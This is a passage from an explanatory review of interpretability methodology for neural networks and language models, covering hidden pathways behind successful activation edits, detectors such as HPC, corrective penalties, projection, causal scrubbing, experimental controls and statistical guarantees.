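The procedure flagged only 4% of the harmless shifts in the artificial network. In the language models, its AUROC among successful edits ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. One likely reason for the inconsistency is that the procedure tests whether *v* could change some output, while a researcher needs to know whether a particular success depended on *v*.

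### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the edit. It requires natural prompts and a choice between two answers, but users don't need to know where a hidden pathway is.

1. For every neuron in the later feed-forward layers, record its range at the final token on natural prompts that lead to the same answer as the edited run. The range runs from the 0.1% to the 99.9% quantile, which leaves out the most extreme values.
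2. Repeat the edited run, but clamp each neuron to its range. Work layer by layer, so that later layers receive the clamped values.
3. Measure how much of the decision disappears.

If G is the gap between the scores of the two answers after the edit, and G′ is the gap after clamping, then

HPC = max(0, sign(G) × (G − G′)) ÷ (median size of the gap on natural prompts).

Suppose the typical natural gap is 4 and the edit produces a gap of 5 in favour of "she". If clamping reduces the gap to 4.6, HPC is (5 − 4.6)/4 = 0.1, and the decision hardly depended on unusual activity. If clamping instead produces a gap of 1 in favour of "he", HPC is (5 + 1)/4 = 1.5. A shift that doesn't change the neurons in later layers adds nothing to HPC.

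The table gives the range of AUROCs among successful edits across the four models and two tasks, the second of which is subject-verb agreement. The method in the last row moves each layer's neuron values onto a flat surface through the 30 nearest natural ones, then clamps them.

| Detector | Some unit or neuron outside its natural range | Every neuron within its natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
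| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Procedure of Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with local surface | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The new units that add directly to the answer's score have a natural range of exactly zero, so clamping switches them off. Liu and Chen use almost the same operation to decide whether an edit was a wrong-mechanism success, which makes the scores of 0.82 to 1.00 in the middle column less impressive. Liu and Chen call the three visible designs a sanity check and say that these scores shouldn't count as evidence of reliability on real pathways.

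HPC mostly does poorly on the more informative test, shown in the right-hand column. It scored 0.94 for GPT-2 on subject-verb agreement, but no higher than 0.70 for any other model and task. Adding the local surface raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models, and to 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B on subject-verb agreement. On the gender task, the scores with it added were only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B. No detector was reliably better than chance for Qwen2.5-7B on that task, and Liu and Chen regard these pathways as an open problem.

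Individual scores are also unstable. When they reran the same code for one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Their averages over many configurations are more trustworthy, and the overall pattern held when they repeated the experiments with other random seeds.

### What a clean result is worth

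In the unaltered models, Liu and Chen counted a success as suspicious if its HPC was above 1. On the planted pathways, this check caught most wrong-mechanism successes in the visible designs but almost none when every neuron stayed in range. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this difference matters. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable at first. A true hypothesis passes the test 80% of the time, and a false one passes 30% of the time, always through a hidden pathway. Suppose also that the check wrongly flags 10% of genuine successes.

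- Without the detector, a success raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73.
- If the detector catches 85% of wrong-mechanism successes, a success that it doesn't flag raises the probability to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.045) ≈ 0.94.
- If it catches only 2%, the same result gives 0.72/(0.72 + 0.294) ≈ 0.71.

A researcher who runs the check on an unknown network doesn't know which of the last two cases applies.

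This limits what the low rates of suspicious successes in unaltered models can prove. The rate was low except in the restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, where the details of the suspicious successes make a hidden pathway plausible but don't confirm it. All of them occurred when the researchers edited the final token, where ordinary alignment search produced only 2 suspicious cases in 808 successes. They involved no normally silent neurons, only neurons that are active on natural prompts but that the edit drove beyond their range. About two thirds still looked suspicious under one of the stricter versions of HPC, and about half did under the version with the local surface.

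The edited activations in these cases were also 2.5 to 7 times further from natural ones than whole patched activations were, by the local-PCA distance. Distance would have flagged these cases, although it was useless for detecting the planted pathways. The planted pathways may therefore not resemble the ones that training produces, in which case the AUROCs in the table are weak evidence of how well natural pathways can be detected.

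HPC also misses pathways that run through attention or other token positions, because it clamps feed-forward neurons only at the final token. In the two largest models, Liu and Chen checked only every second layer after the edit. They took the natural ranges from the same templated prompts they edited, and a separate set would have been a stricter reference.

### Training the search to avoid unnatural activations

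Instead of looking for wrong-mechanism successes afterwards, a researcher can try to prevent them. Alignment search needs this most, because it readily uses hidden pathways. Grant and colleagues add a penalty, the counterfactual-latent loss, to the quantity that the search minimises. For each swap, they first work out which values the hypothesised variables should have afterwards, then average the natural activations that have those values. If *h* is the edited activation and *m* is this average, the penalty is

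½ ‖*h* − *m*‖² − ½ cos(*h*, *m*),

which is smallest when the two vectors coincide. In the adding network, a swap that sets *a* + *b* to 9 and leaves *c* at 3 would have to land near the average activation for inputs such as (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3).

They applied the penalty to a published alignment search on a 7-billion-parameter language model. At small weights, the penalty moved the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. They then built an artificial task with ten classes and used a modified penalty that applies to each variable separately. The earth mover's distance from natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting maps also worked better on classes that the search had not covered.

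The penalty makes the edits better behaved, but Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller shift reduces the risk of a hidden pathway without eliminating it. The penalty also doesn't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. It acts at the edited position, where Liu and Chen found that wrong-mechanism successes can look more natural than genuine ones.

Liu and Chen's penalty measures how far neurons in later layers lie from the values they take on natural prompts with the intended answer. They tested it only on GPT-2. On the gender task, with visible pathways planted, an ordinary search relied on those pathways for 98.5–100% of its successes. With the penalty, that share fell to 4.5–4.7%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

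The penalty did much worse when the search couldn't use the directions that carry the genuine signal. The success rate fell from 66% to 17% in one pathway design, but only from 52.5% to 41% and from 34.5% to 30% in the others. Between 92% and 100% of the remaining successes still came from the planted pathways. A researcher with a false hypothesis is in much the same position, so the penalty helps most when the hypothesis is true. If the variable isn't stored where the hypothesis places it, the search has no genuine signal there for the penalty to steer it towards.

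### Moving an edited activation back

Projection, a more direct correction, replaces the edited activation with a nearby natural-looking one. In Grant and colleagues' four-number example, the edit no longer changed the answer after projection onto mixtures of natural activations, which showed that its earlier success was false. Real activations have thousands of entries, and nobody can write down the region they occupy, so projection needs a model of that region.

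Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained such a model on one billion activations that Meta's Llama models produced on web text. Theirs is a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from data. To correct an edited activation, they rescale it, mix it with an equal share of random noise, and use the model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should keep the meaning of the edit but lose its unnatural features. Adding more noise corrects the activation more strongly but preserves less of the edit.

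One test of the correction was steering, where strong edits often produce garbled text. For 500 random features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the corrected activations gave more fluent text at the same concept strength. The method doesn't need much compute, since the longest training run took 5.6 days on one GPU.

How closely the generated activations match the natural region depends on the language model. Luo and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance between generated and real activations, which compares the averages and spread of two sets of points. For the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the distance was 0.53, not far above the 0.22 between two samples of real activations. For the larger Llama model, it was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between real samples, and activations rebuilt from their features scored 6.91. Luo and colleagues describe the generated activations as nearly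 indistinguishable from real ones, which seems too strong for the larger model.

Fluent text also doesn't make a test valid. The correcting model handles one token at a time, so it can't detect that an edited activation contradicts the tokens around it. Liu and Chen group this model with the distances at the edited position and didn't test it on their planted pathways. The same reservation applies to steering along a fitted surface, as in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. The outputs there resembled the steered model's ordinary ones, which is reassuring, but a hidden pathway can produce such outputs too.

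### Using only recorded activations

A researcher can also avoid constructed activations. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, treats a mechanism hypothesis as a list of activation replacements that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number of an input is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second number, the network answers "true" if either check succeeds, and component C plays no part. The first number passes the check in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so a researcher can run the network on one of these inputs using A's activation from the other. They can take C's activation from any input.

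The algorithm starts at the output and replaces each important activation with one from a random input that has the same value of the hypothesised variable. It then does the same for the components that feed into that activation, so that all the replacements are in place at once. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. The score is 100% if performance doesn't change and 0% if it is no better than with shuffled labels.

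On a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced, a hypothesis that made three claims about the attention heads scored 72%. Hypotheses that made only two of those claims scored 84% or 88%, depending on the pair. More specific hypotheses score lower because they permit more replacements. Redwood Research also tested a common account of induction, in which a model that has read A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. The simple version scored 35% on a two-layer model, and a version that allowed information to flow along several extra routes scored 86%.

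These tests help guard against wrong-mechanism successes. The predicted result is no change, so a hidden pathway that alters the answer lowers the score. However, the tests still put the network in states it never normally enters, because they combine activations from many inputs, up to 51 in the parentheses experiment. Grant and colleagues list causal scrubbing among the methods that deliberately create activations unlike natural ones.

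A false hypothesis can also pass. If two variables always occur together in the data, the method can't show which one a component represents. Sampling two correlated activations independently can also remove interference that hurt the original model, which makes the hypothesis look better than it is. In practice, though, hypotheses have mostly done poorly under the method. A co-author later commented that its negative results led the team to give up interpretability research within months, and that nobody has yet produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy.

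### What staying natural costs

All of these safeguards compare the edited network with what the network does on ordinary inputs, but for an unreachable state there may be nothing to compare it with.

Causal scrubbing can only test states that real inputs can produce. The two accounts of an XOR network described earlier agree on P and Q but disagree about the output when P is 0 and Q is 1, which no input produces. Causal scrubbing replaces P's activation only with one that has the same value of P, and does the same for Q. The combination of P and Q therefore always matches that of a real input, and both accounts get the same score. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can only run tests for which the data contain suitable inputs. Even inputs that the method permits can be too rare, such as a text with a particular first name at three exact positions.

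The counterfactual-latent loss has the same requirement. In their language model experiment, Grant and colleagues found few natural examples with the right values in the dataset, so they generated a suitable text for every swap. This wouldn't work for a sum of 25 in the adding network, because no such input exists.

Projection does run on an unreachable state, but this may be worse than not running, because it can undo the intervention. Suppose a researcher writes in an activation for a sum of 25, and the projection moves it back to the nearest familiar value, 18. With *c* = 3, the network answers 21 instead of the expected 28, which looks like a failed prediction even though the network added correctly. A diffusion model trained on ordinary Othello games might similarly turn an impossible board into a legal one. The researcher could check for this by reading the variable again after the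 projection. But if the projection has kept the intended value, the state is still unreachable, and in that respect the projection has not made it natural.

HPC clamps neurons to the ranges they have on natural runs with the same answer. No natural run of the adding network gives 28, since three digits sum to at most 27. Setting *c* to 0 makes the answer 25, which natural inputs such as (9, 9, 7) also give. But if a neuron's activity grows with *a* + *b*, clamping limits it to its value at *a* + *b* = 18, so the answer drops to about 18. The check would then flag a network that does add, because any mechanism that handles *a* + *b* = 25 correctly has to go beyond its usual range.

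Avoiding unreachable states would lose more evidence than accepting some risk of wrong-mechanism successes. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a correct result had a likelihood ratio of 1.07 on an edit for which both hypotheses predicted the same output. A correct result for the sum of 25 had a ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, even when a network with stored answers had a 30% chance of producing 28 through a hidden pathway.

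The conflict is milder when an unreachable state combines familiar values, as an impossible Othello board can. Grant and colleagues' modified penalty could apply here, because it compares each variable separately with natural activations that share its value. Clamping would also be less likely to cause a false alarm. Many of the neurons described in Othello-GPT respond to only a few squares each, so an impossible board may leave them all within their usual ranges. But a hidden pathway that responds to the unfamiliar combination could also leave them within those ranges, and HPC would then miss it. Adding the local surface might catch such a pathway, but it moves neuron values towards combinations that occur in ordinary games, so it could also flag a genuine response to a board that no game produces.

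## How should such a test be designed, and what does its result show?

No method reliably detects when an intervention succeeds through the wrong mechanism. If the intervention puts the network in a state that no input can produce, there may also be no natural activity to compare it with. The value of a novel intervention therefore depends mostly on what the researcher decides before running it.

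### What to decide before the edit

The researcher starts by writing down the rival hypotheses and what each one predicts. The earlier Othello row had an empty square, three of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. Suppose a move to the empty square is legal only because of this row. The network might apply the full rule, use the shortcut that ignores all but the first of the opponent's discs, or rely on patterns in the list of moves without using a board. Two edits to the board can distinguish these hypotheses.

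| Hypothesis | Flip the opponent's disc next to the empty square | Erase the middle one of the opponent's discs |
|---|---|---|
| Full rule | Move becomes illegal | Move becomes illegal |
| Shortcut | Move becomes illegal | Move stays legal |
| Patterns in the move list | Move stays legal | Move stays legal |

Neither edit separates all three accounts by itself, so the researcher needs both.

A vague hypothesis is easy to read in whatever way fits the result. To prevent this, *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), a benchmark for hypotheses that AI systems propose, has a separate interpreter work out what the written hypothesis implies, because the system that proposed it might rely on observations it never wrote down. The interpreter gives probabilities instead of a single answer, since a hypothesis may leave some consequences open. Interpretability researchers could do the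 same by asking a colleague who hasn't seen any results to fill in a table like the one above. If the colleague can't fill in a cell, the hypothesis is incomplete.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that a falsifiable claim about a model's internals needs a stable causal unit, predictable intervention effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. For an edit, that means settling three things in advance:

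- The label. Whether an injection of "rabbit" that produces "hare" counts as a success depends on whether the feature stands for the word or the animal, and the researcher should decide this before reading the line.
- The strength. A sensible default is the typical difference between natural activations for the old value and the new one. If the researcher raises the strength until the prediction comes true, the result is partly an accommodation.
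- The success measure. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a simplified version of it, making the same severe interventions in both. The simplified version scored 0.67 when the measure was whether the two chose the same digit, but 0.58 when it was how closely their probabilities agreed.

### What to measure

Researchers should report results for reachable and unreachable states separately, because an average can hide failures on the unreachable ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 edits lead to reachable boards. A network that gets all of those right but only half of the rest still scores 95%. In a board game, researchers can sort the edits by searching for a legal game that leads to each board. Almost any text is a permitted input to a language model, so the best available substitute there is to separate values that fit the prompt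 from values that don't.

A network's outputs alone are weak evidence of how it produced them. Hu and colleagues suggest disturbing particular inputs or paths and measuring the intermediate quantities that should depend on them. If a researcher erases the middle disc, the full rule predicts that later neurons responding to that line will become less active, neurons for other lines will barely change, and the score for the move will fall. A hidden pathway could easily produce the last effect, but there is no reason to expect it to produce the other two. The researcher should leave out any quantity that the edit fixes by construction, since it can't contradict the prediction.

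### Four controls

The simplest control replaces the chosen direction with a random one of the same length. If the output changes just as much, any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. This control is easy to pass because a random edit barely changes the activation along any particular direction the network reads. In an activation with 512 entries, the cosine similarity between a random direction and such a direction is typically about 1/√512 ≈ 0.04. A harder control uses the direction for a different variable, such as the disc on a neighbouring square. If that edit doesn't change the move, the original effect depends on what the chosen direction represents, not just on the network reading it.

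Adding the same direction at the wrong place tests whether it pushes the output towards the answer wherever it is added. The hypothesis has to specify the right place in advance, because a search over layers and tokens always finds one that works best. The most useful wrong places to test are those where a rival hypothesis predicts that the edit will work. For example, a model that chooses its rhyme only when it reaches the final word should respond to an edit just before that word, so success there would not be evidence that the model plans its rhymes, even if the edit worked nowhere else.

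Testing an intervention at a range of strengths shows whether its effect appears only beyond natural levels. The hypothesis often also predicts how the effect should change with strength. A variable with two values should switch the output once within the natural range, while a stored sum should move the answer steadily. Liu and Chen provide evidence that exceeding natural levels can affect the result. They ran alignment search on unaltered models, then applied the directions it found at 0.2 to 4 times the normal size in models with planted pathways that the search had never encountered. On the task of choosing "he" or "she", with pathways that pushed neurons outside their usual range, 31% to 63% of successes in the three larger models drew more than half of their margin from the planted pathway.

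The fourth control, a downstream check, makes it unlikely that the success relied on later neurons working outside their natural range. It doesn't rule out pathways in which every neuron stays within its range. Grant and colleagues also suggest a simpler audit, comparing the units that switch on in the edited run with those that switch on for natural inputs. They recommend reporting how far the edit moves the activation, excluding shifts that don't affect later layers, and repeating the edit in different contexts, since a hidden pathway may show up only in some of them.

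### Statistics

The reported result should come from held-out edits, which played no part in finding the direction, choosing the layer or setting the strength.

The number of edits is often much larger than the number of independent results. Suppose a researcher takes 50 games and edits 20 squares in each. Edits to the same game share a list of moves and most of a board. If their results have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 edits carry as much information as

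1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 149

independent ones. A simple remedy is to average the results within each game and calculate the interval from the 50 averages. Ma and Rui's interval for patching the newline in Gemma-3-27B, 0.48 to 0.78, would have shrunk to about 0.54 to 0.72 if they had treated the 100 completions from their five pairs of lines as independent. Liu and Chen make a similar point about their own averages over hundreds of configurations, which share prompts and so aren't independent replicates.

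Asiaee's method attaches guarantees to such scores. Each edit gets a score between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the output matches the prediction. The target is the average score over a population of inputs and interventions that the researcher declares beforehand. If the researcher fixes the number of edits *n* in advance and draws them independently from this population, then with probability at least 1 − δ the observed average lies within

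√(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*))

of the true one. A margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence therefore requires ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738 edits.

This guarantee no longer holds if the researcher watches the results come in and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every edit. With probability at least 95%, all the intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any point. He tested this by checking the interval after every ten samples and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. A tighter type of 95% sequence contained the true average in 96.6% of 500 runs.

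The tighter type of interval also saves computation, because it shrinks faster when the scores vary little. Asiaee applied it to GPT-2 small, which had to complete a sentence with the right name. He ran the model on a corrupted prompt but gave 13 attention heads their activations from an intact prompt, which recovered about 97% of the normal behaviour. Certifying a recovery of at least 90% took 102 samples, compared with 1,875 for the simpler intervals.

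The method covers three other common situations:

- A researcher who wants to concentrate on edits that seem likely to fail can do so by multiplying each result by a weight, which is the edit's probability in the declared population divided by the probability with which the researcher sampled it. Edits that the researcher samples more often than they occur in the population therefore count for less.
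- To compare two hypotheses, the researcher scores both on the same edits and calculates an interval for the difference. In one comparison of two simplified networks the difference was 0.033. The simple interval extended 0.067 to either side and so included zero, while the tighter one extended only 0.016.
- A researcher who tries many layers divides the allowed error among them. With 30 layers and a total error of 5%, each layer gets 0.17%.

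The guarantee covers only the declared population of edits, so a certified score for reachable edits guarantees nothing about unreachable ones. For example, a simplified digit network that kept half of one layer's 512 units matched the original on 99% of swaps when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%.

Asiaee also points out that the method makes the estimate reliable but doesn't establish that the explanation captures the causal structure. A success produced by the wrong mechanism scores 1 like any other, so the interval can be narrow however many of these successes there are. In the GPT-2 experiment, restoring three heads also passed the 90% threshold, after 110 samples, so passing it doesn't show which set of heads is the mechanism.

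### An example with three hypotheses

The rival explanations should include a hidden pathway as a separate hypothesis. Suppose three hypotheses could explain why a network makes legal moves in a board game.

- The board hypothesis is that the network works out its moves from an internal board.
- The surface-statistics rival is that it goes by patterns in the list of moves.
- The hidden-pathway rival is that it normally goes by those patterns too, but also contains an idle pathway that an edited board can activate.

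All three predict legal moves in ordinary games. Their invented starting probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

A researcher edits the board to a new position, and the network makes the predicted moves. Say the probability of this was 0.8 under the board hypothesis, 0.05 under the surface-statistics rival and 0.5 under the hidden-pathway rival. The board hypothesis now has a probability of

(0.45 × 0.8) / (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.83.

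The researcher then runs a downstream check. A successful intervention passes this check with probability 0.9 if the board hypothesis is true and 0.2 if either rival is true, because a success that doesn't come from the normal mechanism probably involves unusual activity. The table also shows what would have happened with other results.

| Evidence | Board | Surface statistics | Hidden pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
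| None yet | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Edit gives the predicted moves | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Predicted moves, and the check passes | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Predicted moves, but the check fails | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Edit gives other moves | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

The successful edit nearly rules out the surface-statistics explanation but makes the hidden pathway slightly more probable than before. Only the check can provide evidence against the hidden pathway, and only if it can detect that kind of pathway. If the pathway keeps every neuron within its usual range and passes the check 90% of the time, the final probabilities are 0.87 for the proposed mechanism, 0.01 for surface statistics and 0.12 for the hidden pathway.

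Repeating the same kind of edit on more boards doesn't help much either, because a hidden pathway that gives the right moves after one flipped disc may well do so after the next hundred. A different kind of edit, such as erasing a disc, is a better test, because there is no particular reason to expect a pathway that happens to work for flipped discs to work for erased ones.

### When the prediction fails

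The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because the prediction also depends on other assumptions. The predicted effect of an edit to a network's activations depends on the hypothesis, the map from activations to variables, and the assumption that the edit was the right size to set the new value. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

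Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list further assumptions behind activation patching. The patched components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate dormant circuits, and the success measure must reflect the property of interest.

How much a failure counts against the hypothesis depends on how well the researcher has tested the rest. Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 0.6, the auxiliary assumptions independently have a probability *q*, and the predicted result appears only if both are true. After a failure, the probability of the hypothesis is

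0.6 × (1 − *q*) / (1 − 0.6 × *q*).

Here *q* is the probability that the test's assumptions hold. If *q* is 0.7, a failed prediction lowers the probability of the hypothesis to 0.31. If the researcher has tested the assumptions and raised *q* to 0.95, the same failure lowers it to 0.07.

*Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018) describes how particle physicists handled this problem in the search for the Higgs boson. They tested the rival theories with the same auxiliary assumptions, and they tested each assumption separately under various conditions, some before they had built the collider and some by using the redundancy of its experiments. An interpretability researcher can likewise use one map and one edit for all the rival hypotheses, then test the map and the edit separately. The table lists some useful follow-ups.

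| What the follow-up shows | Most likely fault |
|---|---|
| Later layers still hold the old value | The edit was too small, or later layers restored the value |
| Later layers hold the new value, but the output ignores it | The hypothesis that the network uses this variable |
| Swapping the whole activation changes nothing | The place named in the map |
| Swaps between ordinary inputs work, but edits to unreachable states fail | The map's extension beyond ordinary values, or the claim that the rule applies there |
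| A map built in a different way passes new edits | The original map |

The second row needs careful interpretation because a probe may read the new value in later layers that never processed it. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit stays there unless something removes it.

Tests in the Othello experiments failed for different reasons. Linear probes couldn't read "black" and "white" because they were the wrong labels. Every method of editing failed in the version of the game where discs never change colour, probably because the hypothesis that the network used a stored colour was wrong.

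A researcher can also test the whole procedure on a network with a known mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues recommend hand-built networks for checking interpretability methods in general. If an edit fails even on a network built to use the hypothesised mechanism, the procedure is at fault. Whatever the researcher revises after a failure, Lakatos's standard requires the new version to predict the results of further edits.

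### Does a claim about ordinary behaviour need unnatural tests?

Researchers who want to explain only how a network handles the inputs it actually receives can argue that its response to an impossible state is irrelevant. Liu and Chen's definition of a harmful shift fits this view. Under their definition, a successful intervention counts against the claim that the model's own mechanism uses an activation if the resulting decision depends on later computation that never occurs in natural runs with the same output. Getting 28 from the adding network after setting *a* + *b* to 25 is then hard to count as support, because no natural run gives 28.

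Others hold that a claim about a mechanism is also a claim about what would happen under different conditions. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* takes this view from the philosophers James Woodward and Carl Craver, and judges hypotheses by what they imply for conditions not yet observed. Asiaee similarly requires an explanation to match the network both on ordinary inputs and when researchers manipulate its internal variables. On this view, anyone who says that the network adds *a* + *b* to *c* is also predicting the answer 28.

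Much of this disagreement is about the range of the claim. A spring scale measures weight by the stretch of its spring, even though a car would break the spring. Similarly, a wrong answer for a sum of 25 counts against the claim that the network adds whatever numbers it holds, but doesn't show that it fails to add digits. Within the spring's normal range, though, the explanation of the scale implies what it would read if someone pulled the spring by hand, even if nobody ever does. A hypothesis about a network likewise implies what the network would do with new combinations of familiar values. The two accounts of the XOR network that disagree only about P = 0 with Q = 1 are therefore different claims about the mechanism, although no input can separate them.

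Such a difference can affect the ordinary behaviour of a language model because its inputs change, unlike the four inputs of XOR. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron makes the model choose the masculine article "el". Nobody can tell from this data whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men, but the answer determines whether the model has a bias about professions, which matters when a text mentions a female doctor. Anyone making a claim about ordinary behaviour therefore has to specify which inputs count as ordinary.

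The evidence required depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Are unreachable states needed? |
|---|---|---|
| An activation contains information about a variable | A probe that is accurate on held-out inputs and clearly better than one on an untrained network | No |
| A direction can control the output | Held-out edits at stated strengths and in varied contexts | No |
| The network uses the variable on ordinary inputs | Swaps between natural activations, with the four controls | No |
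| The network combines its variables by a particular function | Edits on which the rival functions disagree, with measurements of intermediate variables | Only if the rivals agree on every reachable state |
| The function also holds beyond the values in training | Edits to such values, with separate evidence that the map extends to them | Yes |

A hidden pathway undermines the claims further down the table, but not the claim that a direction can control the output. Liu and Chen note that unusual computation may be acceptable for that claim, because it concerns only what the edit achieves.

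Researchers often don't make clear which of these claims they are making. Lin and Liu propose that anyone who makes a causal claim in a paper should say that it is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what follows if the assumptions fail. They checked ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Eight of the ten relied wholly or partly on a score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces behaviour, in place of the assumptions. They chose the papers by hand and only one person coded them, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would seldom show whether a paper had one.
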